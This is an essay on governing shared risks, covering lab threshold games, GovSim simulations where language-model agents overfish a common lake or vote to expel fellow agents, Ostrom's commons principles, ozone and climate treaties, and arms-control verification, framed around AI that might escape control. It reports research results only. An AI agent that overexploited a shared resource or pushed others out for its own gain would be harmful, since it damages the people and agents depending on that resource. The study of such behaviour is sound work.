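Players in the laboratory usually know at least how likely each possible threshold is. No such probabilities exist for AI, and it isn't clear how much this matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experimenters found groups did better when they knew the probabilities than when they had no idea of them, but others found no significant difference. The review of threshold experiments also reports that players who face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players who face none. Warning governments about a point of no return may therefore be worthwhile even if nobody can say where it is.

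### AI agents that share a resource

AI systems increasingly act on behalf of people and companies, so researchers have begun to run similar experiments on them. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. All five run on the same *large language model*, the type of AI behind chatbots. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

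Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

The researchers tested fifteen models and ran most of them five times in each version of the experiment. GPT-4o preserved the resource for all twelve months in 53.3 percent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 percent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 6.7 percent. The other models never did. Many of the smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

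Piatti and colleagues then changed the conditions:

- Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 percent more. In most conversations they had agreed on a safe limit.
- A newcomer whose instructions were to maximise its own profit and ignore the others reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs the other four persuaded it to take less.
- A hint about what would happen if everybody took too much made the resource last four months longer on average.

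The hint is based on *universalization*, the principle in moral philosophy of asking "what if everybody did that?" But it also included the exact amount that would be too much. The number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning, which would fit the human experiments with known thresholds. *Cooperate or Collapse* also found that the models that preserved the resource longest did best on separate tests of whether they could work out the sustainable catch. So the early agents failed largely because they were bad at foreseeing consequences, and much less because they understood the danger and cheated anyway.

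If that were the whole explanation, more capable models would solve the problem, but later evidence is mixed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) makes the GovSim test harder by removing the conversation and the hint, so agents can learn about one another only from past catches.

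### Agents that write their own laws

In the original GovSim, agents could complain about an agent that took too much but could not stop it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) lets them elect a leader, who guides the discussion while each agent still decides its own catch. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets agents propose binding rules, written as short computer programs, after each harvest. A checker tests each proposal and shows what it would do. If a majority votes for the rule, the simulation enforces it in every later round. Rules can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel an agent.

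Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Most were their developers' smaller models. Each agent now needed seven fish per round, and one that ran short and had no savings dropped out for good. A run succeeded if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. Expelling an agent did not count as a failure. Every percentage in this table comes from 40 runs:

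| State of the lake | Successful runs without laws | Successful runs with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful: can supply 50 fish a round, and the agents need 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking: just enough over the whole game, with nothing to spare | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small: falls to 28 fish a round, enough for four agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful lake is large, but it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. Even without laws, 72.5 percent of the runs there lasted all twelve rounds with at least one agent left, compared with 53.3 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figure also includes the pasture and the river, where models did worse than in the lake. When resources were scarce, the newer agents failed almost every time, with or without the power to make laws.

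About 17 percent of all proposals by agents in trouble would have removed an agent whom the preview named, but only 1.6 percent of those proposals passed. Rehm then had agents vote on different versions of one rule. It won approval 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed at once, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. Letting voters read the whole program did not close the gap. If negotiators behave similarly, states may find it easier to agree on harsh penalties for AI violations before anyone knows who will break the rules. Rehm's simulation doesn't test whether states would then apply the penalties, because it enforces its laws automatically.

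Rehm also tried three remedies in the lake that was too small. When one agent could make laws without a vote, 15 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 2.5 percent under majority rule, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. With extended reasoning, 27.5 percent succeeded, and all eleven of those groups survived by expelling members. A common treasury of 100 units produced the same success rate, but ten of its eleven successful groups kept all five agents. The treasury gave agents something to share, so they hardly ever proposed expelling anyone. Buterin's defences are meant to provide a similar margin of safety, although most groups with a treasury still failed.

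The dictator's result is among the few experimental results here on central authority, and it is weak evidence for or against it. Concentrating power removed the deadlock over expulsion, since every expulsion law took effect, but it did not ensure that the laws were good or came early enough. The dictator was also one of the five agents and could not seize the lake by force, so we can learn little about tyranny from the experiment.

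### From the laboratory to governments and companies

A student who gambles in Milinski's game can lose €40, and it isn't obvious how higher stakes would change the results. A government that feared extinction might be far more careful than a student, but it would also have far more to gain from winning a race. The experiments with people are therefore better evidence of which conditions help or hurt cooperation than of how often states would succeed.

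Students are useful subjects because researchers can find similar ones almost everywhere. Herrmann and colleagues used this to keep age and social class roughly constant across their cities. Contributions under punishment still ranged from 29 to 90 percent of what players had, so results from one university can't be assumed to hold for people in general, let alone for a cabinet or a board of directors. Advisers, lawyers and rival departments influence the decisions of such bodies. They may restrain the desire for revenge that undermined cooperation in some cities, but also the anger that sustained it in others.

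Most of these games also make the players equal. In Milinski's design everybody has €40 and owes the same fair share, which gives the group an obvious bargain to settle on. Some later experimenters gave players different amounts of money. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* refers in its full title to "the disproportionate contributions of the poor". Countries that lead in AI and countries that lag behind have no obvious fair share, because an equal pause preserves the leader's advantage and an equal limit on computing power removes it.

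Researchers can repeat an experiment thousands of times with simulated agents, but the agents are poor substitutes for people. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a comparison with twenty datasets of human behaviour, in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. The agents' choices also depend heavily on wording. In Rehm's tests, one added sentence could move agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. In both GovSim and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all the agents in a group are copies of one model, whereas rival states would probably use different systems with conflicting instructions. The results are more useful as direct evidence about AI agents that manage shared resources for their owners.

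The most important difference is that nobody in these games with people can gain permanent dominance by cheating, and repeated-game reasoning fails when someone can. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* moves GovSim closer to this situation by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. But that agent has its power from the start, so the others never face the choice that matters most for AI, which is whether to hold back when a rival may be about to gain such power.

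## Field studies of local commons

Herders, fishers and farmers who share a resource have far more to lose than a student in an experiment, and some communities have managed the same land together for over 500 years. Economists call a pasture or a fishery a *common-pool resource* when it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" that the users of such a resource would inevitably ruin it. A herder who adds a cow to an open pasture gets all of the cow's milk, but everyone shares the damage to the grass, so all the herders keep adding cows. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) quotes his remedy, "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". Many scholars and officials concluded that an outsider, usually the government, had to step in.

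Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career collecting evidence against this view. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), the revised text of her Nobel lecture, she points out that prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are stuck because the police keep them apart, while villagers can talk to one another and change the rules. She didn't claim that villagers always succeed. Whether a group can solve the dilemma varies from place to place, so researchers have to study individual cases.

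### A pasture that lasted and a lake that didn't

The Alpine village of Törbel, in the Swiss canton of Valais, is famous among scientists partly for a 1483 treaty that regulated its common land, Swissinfo reports. *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (Netting, 1976) describes villagers who held high pasture, forest, water and paths in common, while each household had its own fields, hay meadows and buildings. The villagers were evidently familiar with private property and chose it for only some kinds of land.

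From 1517, no villager in Törbel could send more cows up to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. His winter hay came largely from his own meadows, which his neighbours could see, so a breach would have been hard to hide. *Governing the Commons*, the 1990 book in which Ostrom set out her theory, describes how the village enforced the rule. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. The villagers also counted the cows as soon as they went up, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. Cattle owners met every year to elect officials and discuss the rules, and all citizens voted on the village statutes. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture.

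Ostrom found that penalties in long-lived commons tend to start very low and rise if somebody keeps breaking the rules. A small fine shows the offender that people are watching, and it doesn't drive away a neighbour whose labour the village needs. She and her colleagues found no group that followed the strategy used in many repeated-game models, in which one act of cheating ends cooperation forever.

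In the 1990s, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities for Chilika Lake, on India's east coast. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) uses the case to illustrate what can happen when users have no accessible way to settle disputes. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four community members were shot. The national government then tried to mediate, but this had not yet proved workable when a researcher wrote up the case.

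Governments can also damage a commons that works. Nepal's government replaced five farmer-owned irrigation systems with the Chiregad system, which used modern engineering works. The designers didn't study the farmers' rules for sharing water. According to Ostrom and colleagues, the new system never supplied water consistently to more than two of the villages the old systems had served, and the land produced less than before. Chiregad was fairly typical. At the far ends of the canals, farmers on 97 farmer-owned systems got the equivalent of 2.4 full growing seasons from their land, compared with 1.8 on 21 government systems.

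*Revisiting the Commons* also compares neighbouring grasslands in three countries. About a tenth of the pasture was degraded in Mongolia, where herders kept their traditional group ownership and moved with the seasons. About three quarters was degraded in Russia, where the state had imposed collectives, and over a third in China, which had tried collectives and then divided the pasture among households. The countries differ in much besides ownership, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, but neither of Hardin's remedies reliably protected the grass.

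A field experiment in Colombia provides cleaner evidence on outside enforcement. Villagers who depended on local forests played a game about harvesting trees. In five villages, they could discuss what to do. In five others, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a fine for exceeding the limit. People under the imposed rule harvested more than people who could talk. An AI inspectorate that rarely inspected might do similar harm if it replaced existing cooperation. The experiment didn't test an authority that inspects everyone.

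### Eight principles and how they fared

Ostrom's team screened over 500 case studies for those that recorded who the users were, what they did, which rules they had and what condition the resource was in. They ended up with 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Ostrom hoped to learn which specific rules worked, but the rules varied too much. The team found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take. So she looked for broader features that lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight "design principles".

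Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. They split three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of successful cases among those with each feature and among those without it:

| Principle in plain words | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
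| 1. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. People who benefit more also contribute more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
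| 5. Penalties fit the seriousness and circumstances of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small governing bodies sit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in Nepal show the difference they make. In one, the households hired two guards, paid them and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. Nesting small bodies within larger ones, the principle closest to polycentric governance, has the weakest evidence, and its link with success could be due to chance.

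Many case studies didn't mention every principle, so some rows rest on few cases. The 60 studies that openly assessed Ostrom's principles were no more favourable than the 31 that never mentioned them, which suggests that researchers' admiration for her didn't bias the results.

More recent work suggests that how much each principle matters depends on the setting. In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear membership was important where the resource moves around, as fish do, while monitoring was more important where it stays put. A fair match between what people contribute and what they take was important everywhere.

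### The trouble with studying survivors

Anthropologists are more likely to visit a pasture that has lasted 500 years than one that villagers ruined in 1650. Suppose a thousand villages each had a 1 percent chance per year of destroying their commons, whatever rules they followed. After 200 years, about 134 would still have their commons. A visitor to one of these villages might credit its rules for two centuries of success that were only luck. The review by Cox and colleagues reduces this problem by including failures, but it covers only those that someone chose to write about.

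Cause and effect can also run backwards. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition. The study suggests that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. Similarly, a thriving pasture might make it easier for neighbours to trust one another and hold meetings.

The best answer to both problems comes from trials in six countries that Tara Slough and colleagues published in 2021. They randomly chose 400 communities to receive help setting up monitoring and compared them with 347 others. Monitoring modestly reduced people's use of the resource. This is good evidence that monitoring helps, even when outsiders suggest it, but the effect is much smaller than the gap between successes and failures in the table.

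### Applying the principles to AI

If AI developers share a commons, it is the world's margin of safety. Each developer who builds a system that might escape control leaves less of that margin for everyone else. Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why global commons are harder to manage than local ones: more participants, greater cultural differences, closer links between resources, faster change, the need for every state to consent, and the lack of a second planet to experiment on. AI largely avoids the first problem, at least while so few developers lead the field.

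Törbel had a *clear boundary*, which a short list of users does not quite provide. The villagers could turn away a stranger's cow, but a treaty among the leading AI powers could not stop another state from building a data centre. Like the outsiders at Chilika Lake, newcomers would have no agreed way to settle their claims. Boundaries also create losers. Many Swiss commons gave poorer residents limited access or none, and countries behind in AI would have reason to suspect that a limit agreed now was meant to keep them behind.

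AI looks most promising on *visible use*, because a very large data centre needs so much power and cooling that it is hard to hide. Computing power could therefore serve the same purpose as winter hay in Törbel, as something visible that limits something harder to observe. The limit would weaken as developers learned to do more with the same chips, just as Törbel's rule would have weakened if cows had begun to need less hay. Inspectors outside the building also can't tell whether the machines are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous new system. And nobody knows how to measure how much of the world's margin of safety is left, whereas villagers can see when their grass is getting thin.

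The strong results for accountable monitors suggest that inspectors should answer to every party to an agreement. States would probably trust such inspectors more than a rival's intelligence service, though they might still fear that inspections would expose their military secrets.

Törbel's families had *repeated dealings* because they expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture. The main AI powers also expect to deal with one another for a long time, on trade and other matters, unless one of them thinks it is about to win permanent dominance. Strong defences make such dominance harder to win, but they could also weaken cooperation. Cox and colleagues cite an argument by Singleton and Taylor that Ostrom's successful communities worked because their members were vulnerable to one another. If that is right, powers that nobody can hurt may find it harder to enforce agreements with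 one another. They would still be vulnerable to one another's AI accidents, but only governments that took that danger seriously would feel pressure to cooperate.

Törbel adopted its rule about winter feed 34 years after its treaty, but AI developers may release several generations of systems in the time it takes to negotiate and revise an agreement. Villagers could also outvote a stubborn neighbour, whereas an international treaty binds only the states that accept it, so any government whose participation is essential can hold out for special terms.

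*Graduated penalties* suit small offences, such as filing a safety report late or skipping a minor test. They make little sense for a secret attempt to build an uncontrollable system, because the first offence might do so much damage that there is no chance to apply a harsher penalty later. This may matter less than it seems, since graduated penalties had some of the weaker support in the review. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the one that managed its forest well applied them strictly.

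The comparison has a larger gap on *recognition by the state*, because even very independent villages have had a state above them. In New Mexico, farming communities that share irrigation channels have long taken disputes between them to outside courts, and court-approved agreements more than a century old still determine how they divide the water. AI companies also have governments above them, which could back a safety agreement between companies or block it under competition law. Rival states have no such authority above them, so the field studies are good evidence that people can govern themselves under a state that leaves them room to do so, but much weaker evidence that states can govern themselves.

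Having many sets of rules is also different from nesting them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes AI governance as so fragmented that firms are unsure which principles and standards to follow. Törbel's cattle owners, by contrast, knew whose rules applied because they got their authority from the village statutes.

AI meets the condition of *tolerable errors* least well. Ostrom and colleagues point out that people who ruined a pasture could once move to another. Nobody could move away from an AI that had escaped control worldwide. Having few developers and large buildings would make cheating easier to detect, but missing even one AI project could be fatal, whereas a village could miss nine cheats out of ten and still have a good pasture.

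## Treaties on the ozone layer and the climate

Unlike most villages with a well-run commons, the countries that share the atmosphere have no state above them, but they have still made treaties about two threats to it. One was the loss of the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer. The other is climate change, which comes mainly from burning fossil fuels. Countries have given up nearly all use of CFCs, but greenhouse gas emissions remain close to their record high.

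### What made the Montreal Protocol work

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. By 2009 every country had ratified it, according to the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre points out that negotiations began before anybody was sure how much harm CFCs did or what giving them up would cost.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than most. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and that the companies making them were the best placed to make the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol closed these companies' market for CFCs but opened one for substitutes. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about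 $21 billion and bring it benefits worth over $3.5 trillion. If the United States acted alone, the estimated benefits were still over $1.3 trillion, so it had good reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did.

Other countries had less to gain, and CFC factories could have moved to any country that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. A country outside the treaty would lose its supply or its customers. The threat was believable because members would gain from applying the ban, which would keep production from moving abroad. Barrett reports that members never had to carry it out.

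Trade limits on outsiders work better as more countries join the treaty. In the earlier example of a hundred countries, each one that cut pollution paid 2.5 and gained 1, so it lost 1.5 by joining. Suppose that each member's trade limits cost an outsider 0.03. With 20 members, staying out costs 0.6, which is less than the 1.5 lost by joining. With more than 50 members, staying out costs more than 1.5, so every remaining country does better by joining.

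A treaty like this has to get past the early stage, when joining isn't yet worthwhile. The Protocol's ratification threshold helped, because no state's obligations began until at least 11 states had ratified, and those states had to account for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. So a government could ratify without fear of being left almost alone in a costly agreement.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and didn't want to pay to repair it. The treaty gave them more time to phase out CFCs, and in 1990 members added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the cost. This let poorer countries afford to join and avoid the expense that the trade limits imposed on non-members. China and India both joined after members agreed to create the fund. By July 2007 it had received $2.27 billion.

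### How exposure stopped illegal CFC-11

The Protocol faced a serious test of enforcement in 2018. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, was falling in the atmosphere only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Countries had reported almost no production for years, so somebody was probably making the gas illegally.

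The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace at least 40 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 world emissions had returned to about their 2008–12 average.

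No international police force took part. Scientists from several countries had measured the air independently, so no government could hide the gas or easily dismiss the finding. But the culprits appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to protect them. The case is good evidence that exposure can make a capable state enforce a rule it already accepts, but much weaker evidence that it would make a great power give up a secret programme it valued.

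The increase also took about six years to detect, a delay the ozone layer could withstand. Few stations were close enough to other possible sources to trace the rest of the increase.

### Kyoto and Paris

The main climate treaties lack most of the Montreal Protocol's incentives. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5 percent on average from 1990 levels. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country makes a pledge, but each chooses its own.

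| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | Every member, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised countries | Each member sets its own target |
| How long the limits last | Permanently | 2008–12 in the first round | Members make new pledges every five years |
| Cost to a country that stays out | It loses trade in CFCs and products containing them | None | None |
| What happens to a member that falls short | Help and warnings, then possible loss of treaty privileges | It must make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next round | Other countries can criticise it |

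Kyoto had a ratification threshold too, but no penalty for staying out. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised ones that had together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States, with 36 percent, refused, so the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia had a generous limit. By 2005 its emissions were 29 percent below that limit, largely because its economy had collapsed in the 1990s, and it could sell the surplus permits.

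The Kyoto Protocol's penalty was weak because the offender had to impose it on itself. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next round. But its limit for that round needed its consent, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Other members could bar it from trading permits, but this would change permit prices and hurt some countries that had obeyed the rules.

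Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. The WTO could not compel the United States to comply, but its rules allowed the injured party to retaliate.

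In Barrett's account, a climate treaty has to attract enough countries, make them comply, and require deep cuts, all at the same time. Progress on one often makes another harder. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Granting it brought more countries in but reduced what the treaty achieved. Every country that stayed in Kyoto's first round eventually complied on paper, several by buying credits, but Canada withdrew before the final accounting.

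Barrett recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. Aluminium is one of his candidates, because 12 countries produced 82 percent of it. Governments later did something similar for hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that replaced many CFCs and turned out to warm the climate. In 2016 they extended the Montreal Protocol, with its trade rules and fund, to limit these gases.

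### What action at many levels achieved

Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, agreed that the world needed a climate treaty but thought it dangerous to do nothing until one existed. She argued that cutting emissions also brings local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower heating bills, which give families, cities and companies their own reasons to start. People are also more willing to make sacrifices if they trust others to do their share, and small groups can build that trust more easily.

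She could already point to many examples. More than a thousand American mayors had promised to cut emissions at least 5 percent below 1990 levels, ten states were setting up a joint carbon market, and one college had cut dormitory electricity use by 32 percent through feedback, education and incentives.

Ostrom also described how such efforts go wrong. Factories may move to places with weaker rules, unqualified inspectors may approve projects, and companies may exploit the system. Under one of Kyoto's schemes, refrigerant makers could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product that is a powerful greenhouse gas. The credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerants, so companies had a reason to produce more of the gas to destroy it.

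Jouni Paavola examined two voluntary programmes in his chapter of Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012). In one, 550 local governments together cut emissions by 3 percent, or 60 million tonnes, between 1990 and 2006, and saved about $35 for each tonne. In the other, large cement companies cut emissions per tonne of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, by 6 percent over the same period, but their output rose by half, so their total emissions grew by 35 percent. Paavola concluded that voluntary programmes do best at cuts that save money, which by one estimate made up only about a third of the cuts needed by 2030.

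All these efforts have fallen far short, according to the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary, puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Current pledges would cut world emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but keeping warming as close to 1.5°C as is still possible would require a 45 percent cut.

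The situation has improved somewhat. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 but by 0.8 percent a year in the following decade. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 percent higher. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and its 2026 successor both project 2.8°C under current policies.

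Cheaper technology probably explains much of this improvement, though nobody knows exactly how much. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. UNEP reports that new solar power now costs less than new coal or gas power in most of the world. A government that wants cheap electricity will build solar farms even if it doesn't trust other countries to cut emissions. The Energy Transitions Commission, which campaigns for clean energy, estimates that electrification could now remove about 60 percent of world emissions at little or no extra cost.

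Policies below the global level have had measurable effects too. In 2020, Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin compared European emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the EU's carbon market. They found that the market had prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, or almost 4 percent of the EU's total. Unlike a mayor's promise, the market has binding limits that courts can enforce.

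Technology and policy are also hard to separate because governments helped make solar power cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, China supported the factories that made panels, and the rest of the world then bought the panels for much less. This supports Ostrom's claim that useful action can start in a few places without a global regime. It is weaker support for her hope that such action would build trust, since other countries adopted solar power largely because it was cheap.

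Trust among the largest emitters remains fragile. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and UNEP has removed the American pledge from its global calculations. This removal is the main reason the gap between pledges and policies appears smaller, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). That increase was more than twice what Paavola's 550 local governments had cut in 16 years.

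### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and penalize countries that stay out by putting the same small tariff on all imports from them. In his model, only groups making minimal cuts were stable without penalties, but even modest tariffs could hold together a large group making deep cuts. A higher carbon price needs a higher tariff, because members would save more by leaving.

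Nordhaus assumed that countries facing the tariff would not retaliate. Barrett had warned in 2008 that broad trade penalties might start a trade war, especially if the penalized countries thought the climate agreement unfair.

The EU is now trying a more limited measure. Since January 2026, importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from producing these goods. The charge follows the EU's carbon price, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself by taxing carbon at home. India, Brazil and Turkey have been developing carbon markets, perhaps partly because of the charge.

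Europe's measure only partly tests Nordhaus's idea. Barrett distinguishes between border charges that keep dirty production from gaining an advantage and penalties meant to force countries to join. The EU's charge is the first kind. It applies to a few goods, and only when they are exported to Europe, so a country remains free to pollute in making everything else. Importers won't start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until 2027, and the charge rises gradually until 2034, so it is too early to know how far other countries will change their policies.

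### Whether AI meets the conditions

The ozone treaty shows that countries can enforce a costly agreement themselves if exclusion hurts those left out more than it hurts the members, and if everyone has an acceptable substitute for what they give up. AI only partly meets the first condition. A country that couldn't buy advanced chips or use the leading AI services would suffer, and a few companies in a few countries supply most of them. The threat of losing access could help bring smaller states into an agreement, but it would be less effective against the United States or China, which have their own AI industries and could do serious damage by retaliating. Kyoto had a similar weakness, since its members had no way to punish the United States without hurting themselves too much.

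The condition about substitutes is harder to meet. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance would not accept a less capable system. Narrower AI could be good enough for many commercial purposes, and today's leading companies would be well placed to sell it, as the CFC makers were to sell substitutes for CFCs. A cheap and reliable way to control superintelligence, which nobody has yet, would also serve as a substitute, because developers could then have the benefits of superintelligence without the danger.

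The ozone and steel cases also show how slow this kind of enforcement can be. The American steel tariffs lasted about 21 months before the threat of retaliation ended them, and illegal CFC-11 production went undetected for years. A secret AI project might be finished before other powers could detect it or force it to stop.

Barrett thinks countries would need no penalties to stay behind a line if they all knew that crossing it would be catastrophic, just as they would need none to cooperate against an asteroid that was certain to strike. With AI, as in the threshold experiments, nobody knows where the line is. Uncertainty did not prevent the Montreal Protocol, but giving up CFCs proved cheap, while a country that delayed superintelligence could lose its lead.

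## The record of arms control

Arms control requires more of rivals than the ozone and climate treaties do, because each side gives up something it might need to defend itself against the other. That makes it the closest precedent for limits on AI, which governments value partly for military reasons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) observes that states have mostly armed without agreed limits, both now and in the past. In 2016 the world's armed forces cost $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output.

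The rarity of arms control agreements is puzzling, because two rivals that each build a thousand tanks may be no safer from each other than if neither had built any, and both are poorer. The usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states often refuse because the inspectors would learn too much.

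### What inspectors might learn

Their mechanism works as follows:

1. One state agrees not to build a weapon, and its rival offers something in return, such as better terms in a dispute between them.
2. The rival must be likely to detect cheating in time to respond. Otherwise the first state would cheat.
3. Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough, and the two states can make a "closed" deal, without inspectors.
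4. If spies and satellites can't, the first state has to let inspectors in, which makes it an "open" deal.
5. Inspectors looking for one weapon may also see where other weapons are, how little ammunition is in store, or how the ruler's bodyguards work.
6. If that knowledge would tempt the rival to attack or to start arming, the first state refuses. When no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they make no deal, even though a deal would have left both better off.

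Invented numbers can illustrate the second step. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 50 to a cheat, each attempt to build it costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and keeping the agreement is worth 10. Before counting the possible loss of the agreement, an attempt has an expected gain of 4. The cheat loses the 10 if the other side catches the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds, because everybody then knows about the weapon. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the total chance of losing the 10 reaches 40 percent, so the other side has to catch a third of the attempts that haven't succeeded. If attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, it has to catch seven eighths of them. A state that could build the weapon quickly therefore has to accept much closer inspection.

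The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. The other side would see any cheating begin and could respond as it would have without a deal. This reasoning may be weaker for a pause in AI development, because a state that had stopped its own research would need time to restart.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors'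 latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

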